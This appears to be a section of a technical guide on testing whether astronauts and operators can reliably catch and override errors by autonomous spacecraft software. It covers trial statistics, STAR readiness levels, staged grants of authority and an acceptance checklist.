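Each claim needs its own trials. If a team divides 60 trials equally among four kinds of seeded failure and sees no failed overrides, the upper limit for each kind is still 18 per cent. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that repeating identical conditions shows how much a system varies but leaves other conditions untested. A perfect record against one steering fault at 500 metres is therefore weak evidence about the same fault at 100 metres. The same arithmetic applies to unnecessary overrides, so the team also needs enough trials in which the AI is right.

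### Repeated trials with the same people

The formulas assume independent trials, but an astronaut who misses one error is more likely than her colleagues to miss the next. If *r* is the correlation between results from the same person, then roughly

equivalent independent trials = (people × trials each) / (1 + (trials each − 1) × r)

Ten astronauts with six trials each complete 60 trials. With a correlation of 0.3 between trials by the same astronaut, these provide as much information as 60 / 2.5, or 24, independent trials. If nobody fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 12 per cent, whereas treating all 60 trials as independent would give 5 per cent.

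More trials per person help only a little. However often those ten astronauts repeat the test, their results can never count as more than 10 / 0.3, or about 33, independent trials. Reaching the equivalent of 59 independent trials with six trials per person would take 25 astronauts.

If nobody fails during a test, the team can't estimate the correlation from it and has to use a value from earlier tests. The report should show how much the choice of value matters. The same 60 trials are equivalent to 40 independent trials if the correlation is 0.1, but only 17 if it is 0.5.

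Surprise is even harder to test, because each person has only one first failure. If all ten astronauts catch theirs, the true miss rate for first failures could still be as high as 26 per cent.

### When there are too few astronauts

A programme can add evidence from other operators, computer models, training and flight. The reviewer should assess each source separately, and should not count ten astronauts and 1,000 simulated operators as 1,010 trials.

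Test pilots and simulator instructors can supply many of the trials if they receive the same training as the crew. If 59 of them did one trial each and all succeeded, the result would support a claim of 95 per cent success, but only about test pilots and instructors. The ten astronauts can fly the same scenarios as a check, although a group that small would reveal only a large difference between the groups. Such differences have occurred with the Daphne-AT assistant, which made students faster but had no significant effect on the speed of HERA crews.

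A computer model of the operator can cover far more situations than tests with people can. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews such models for aviation. Some run in a simulation and predict how an operator will perform. Others are mathematical descriptions that let engineers prove that a property holds in every situation the model covers.

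Reaching for the control, the final movement of an override, is fairly easy to model. Under Fitts's law, the time it takes rises with the logarithm of the ratio of the control's distance to its width, so halving a button's width adds as much time as doubling its distance. Noticing and understanding a problem are harder to model because they depend on workload, trust and awareness, which Wang and Pinto describe as difficult to define precisely or measure directly.

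A computer can simulate a million astronauts overnight, but they all share the assumptions of one model, and running more simulations cannot show whether those assumptions are right. The model is most useful for finding the scenarios with the smallest margins, so that the team can use its few trials with real astronauts to test those. The team should also record the model's predictions before those trials and compare them with the results.

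Astronauts already spend many hours in simulators, so evaluators can test them repeatedly during training with little extra effort. The training records can show how quickly skill develops and fades. They are weak evidence of how astronauts would respond to a surprise, because trainees expect instructors to introduce faults. The software may also change several times before the flight, so earlier results may not apply to the version flown.

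Flight data shows actual crews and controllers making decisions with real consequences. However, the sample size for judging overrides is the number of times the AI went wrong, so 12 flights without an AI error include no trials of an override. Pooling data from many missions would help. In *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, Jones, Stafford and colleagues propose that future missions store data on every anomaly, and that a group of existing missions begin sharing theirs, including notes by the people involved. Their work brought together NASA, the US Air Force and Space Force, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites.

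Fifteen experts from these agencies rated 11 obstacles to trusted autonomy. The lack of published anomaly data was the only one that most of them thought would take little new technology to solve. Manufacturers' reluctance to share data is a bigger problem than the technology. Even shared data would come from different vehicles and displays, so a reviewer would have to judge how much of it applies.

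### How a report can mislead

A report can contain enough trials and still give the wrong impression. These problems usually leave signs:

| Problem | Sign in the report | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Participants expected failures | Every session contained one, or detection improved sharply after the first | Results for first failures alone |
| Participants had practised the scenarios | The test failures also appear in the training plan | Trials with equivalent failures that nobody had practised |
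| A mean hides slow responses | There is no 95th percentile or share of late overrides | All the times, and the number of people who never intervened |
| Trust ratings replace behaviour | The conclusions rest on questionnaires | Counts of right and wrong advice accepted and rejected |
| The team discarded runs | It analysed fewer runs than it started | The reason for each exclusion, and the result with those runs included |
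| The AI changed after the test | The version tested differs from the flight version | A list of changes and the tests that followed |

Excluding runs can change the conclusion. If a team starts 60 independent trials, excludes four because of "simulator problems" and reports 56 successes out of 56, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5 per cent. If the four excluded runs were really failed overrides, the limit is about 15 per cent. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as a run in which the power was cut before the fault appeared, but the team should decide which runs to exclude without knowing whether the operator succeeded.

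The Department of Defense guidebook separates trust, a person's attitude that varies with experience and personality, from trustworthiness, a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. Trust questionnaires are easy to run and nearly everyone completes them, but even when the ratings are high, a reviewer needs evidence of trustworthiness and of whether people's reliance on the system matches it.

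### When an update requires a new test

The team needs to test with people again if an update changes what the operator sees, how the AI fails or how an override works. A fix to a data-logging routine should change none of these, and engineers can confirm this by running both versions on the same inputs. If only the abort control has moved, the team can repeat the override trials and keep its earlier results on understanding.

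Retraining a neural network is risky because its remaining errors may become harder to spot even as it becomes more accurate. Suppose the old version makes five errors in 100 diagnoses and operators catch 80 per cent of them, so one gets through. The new version makes only two errors per 100, but they are so plausible that operators catch just 25 per cent, so 1.5 get through. After retraining, the team should find the new version's errors and test operators on those.

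*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) summarises a scale for machine learning in which a system in service drops from level 9 to level 7 if developers alter it because of monitoring or user feedback. At level 7, a team tests it again in specific scenarios. This rule is a sensible default for learned AI on a crewed vehicle.

Small updates can also add up to a change that needs testing, even if each one looks too minor to test. Engineers should therefore compare every new version with both the previous version and the last one that operators tested.

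An AI that keeps learning while in use changes without any planned update. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, a change that people might barely notice. A system can also lose what it learned about rare situations as it adapts to common ones, and a crew most needs it to be predictable in rare situations.

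The simplest solution is to stop the AI learning during the mission. If the AI keeps learning, the programme needs to rerun a fixed set of cases regularly and limit how far the AI's answers may drift before it loses its authority to act.

### The STAR levels

Engineers often rate new technology on NASA's technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in missions. Hobbs and colleagues argue that this scale suits hardware better than decision-making software. They proposed Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness (STAR) levels, which rate the autonomy and people's trust in it separately. STARS, the satellite research programme, is a different project.

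| Level | Evidence about the autonomy | Evidence about trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea, with some risks considered | The designer finds the concept acceptable |
| 2 | Simple simulations, with safety and user concerns listed | The designer understands how it performs |
| 3 | Basic functions work in low-fidelity simulation | A tester finds it acceptable and understandable |
| 4 | A prototype works in a small but sufficient set of scenarios | A tester agrees across several conditions, including some that could cause errors |
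| 5 | It runs in real time on realistic inputs, and operators can see how it decides | An operator agrees in a simulated environment |
| 6 | Flight-standard code passes normal and off-nominal tests on suitable hardware | An operator agrees in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype works in space or somewhere closely similar | An operator agrees in the operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system passes all formal tests, and operations teams understand it well enough to direct it | An operator agrees across several conditions, including known causes of error |
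| 9 | It has succeeded in missions for several programmes and remains under monitoring | The whole community of operators accepts and understands it |

Rating operators' trust separately from the system's maturity reveals mismatches that signal a problem. Operators are overconfident if they trust an immature system, and may underuse a mature one if they distrust it. The scale also requires operators' own judgement from trust level 5 upwards, so a developer cannot reach the higher levels through software tests alone.

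The levels are much less useful as pass marks. They don't specify a number of trials, an error rate or a time limit, and one enthusiastic volunteer's approval could be enough to meet "acceptable to an operator". Even universal acceptance at level 9 would not prove that operators catch errors, because they can all grow complacent. Level 7 also appears to contain a drafting mistake, since it describes the software as early prototypes, in the same words as level 3, although level 6 already requires flight-standard code.

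Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the scale with a hypothetical neural network that docks satellites. They present the levels as a starting point for discussion and ask anyone who applies them to report on the attempt, successful or not. A reviewer who sees a STAR level in a test report should therefore treat it as a summary and ask for the results behind it.

### Trust before testing, and testing before trust

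The highest levels require experience in space, but mission managers are reluctant to fly software that they don't yet trust. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues described this problem in the mid-2000s in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, for software that makes decisions too complex for conventional programs, such as planning activities or diagnosing faults. They argued that a long history of use may be the best source of trust in complex software, but software can't build that history until managers trust it enough to fly it.

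NASA's Deep Space 1 probe shows why both sides are reasonable. NASA originally planned to have the Remote Agent software control the spacecraft for the whole mission, but reduced this to partial control during two non-critical weeks. In flight, part of the software locked up because of an error that earlier testing had missed. The managers had been right to limit the software's authority, and the engineers learned about the error only because the software flew.

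Jones and colleagues found that the agencies still cannot easily predict how long or how rigorously to test an autonomous system before trusting it, and that they still lack agreed ways to turn a successful demonstration into trust.

The best solution is to give the AI authority in small steps. Freed and colleagues suggest letting software adjust the timing of planned actions first, then their order, then the method, and only later the goals. NASA gradually gave authority to AEGIS, software that chooses scientific targets for Mars rovers. It first sent AEGIS to Opportunity in 2009, almost six years after the rover landed, and let the software plan observations before letting it carry them out. AEGIS later entered routine use on Curiosity and became part of Perseverance's main mission.

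Trust grew in the same way during a year-long test of a water recovery system at Johnson Space Center. AI control software managed about 200 sensors and actuators. At first, engineers insisted that someone stay overnight to watch it, but after three months they let it run unattended. The software ran unattended for 98.75 per cent of the test.

That record shows that the engineers trusted the software and that it usually worked, but not that they would have caught its errors. About every six weeks, after the last check of the evening, faulty network data stopped part of the software from communicating with the part that ran the equipment. On the ground, this meant lost test time, but a crew asleep on the way to Mars would have more at stake.

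Safer places to test would make the early steps easier. Jones and colleagues recommend shared test facilities on the ground and in space, starting with a search for spacecraft near the end of their lives. They also want operators to be better educated and to have a role in design. Hobbs and colleagues describe another method, in which two satellites 50 kilometres apart behave as if they were one kilometre apart, so a steering error cannot cause a collision.

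When a programme gives an AI more authority as it succeeds, those successes also give operators reasons to check it less, and more flights won't solve this. The programme should therefore repeat its seeded-failure tests before each increase in authority, with operators who have become used to the AI working.

### Acceptance checklist

A reviewer can also accept a system for some tasks and withhold approval for others. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends this kind of certification, which resembles the way trainees qualify for one task at a time. For each task, the reviewer should be able to answer yes to these questions:

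- Did the team set the pass marks, the number of trials and the rules for excluding runs before the test?
- Are there enough trials for each claim, after allowing for repeated trials with the same people?
- Does the report give results for first failures separately?
- Does it count unnecessary overrides as well as missed errors?
- Does it give the share of overrides that came too late, including people who never intervened?
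- Did the participants, workload and communication delay match the mission?
- Does the report account for every run that the team started?
- Does it keep astronaut results separate from those of other operators and computer models?
- Will the mission use the same AI version, displays and override controls as the test?
- If operators cannot intervene reliably, does a runtime guard, an automatic abort or a limit on the AI's authority cover the failure?
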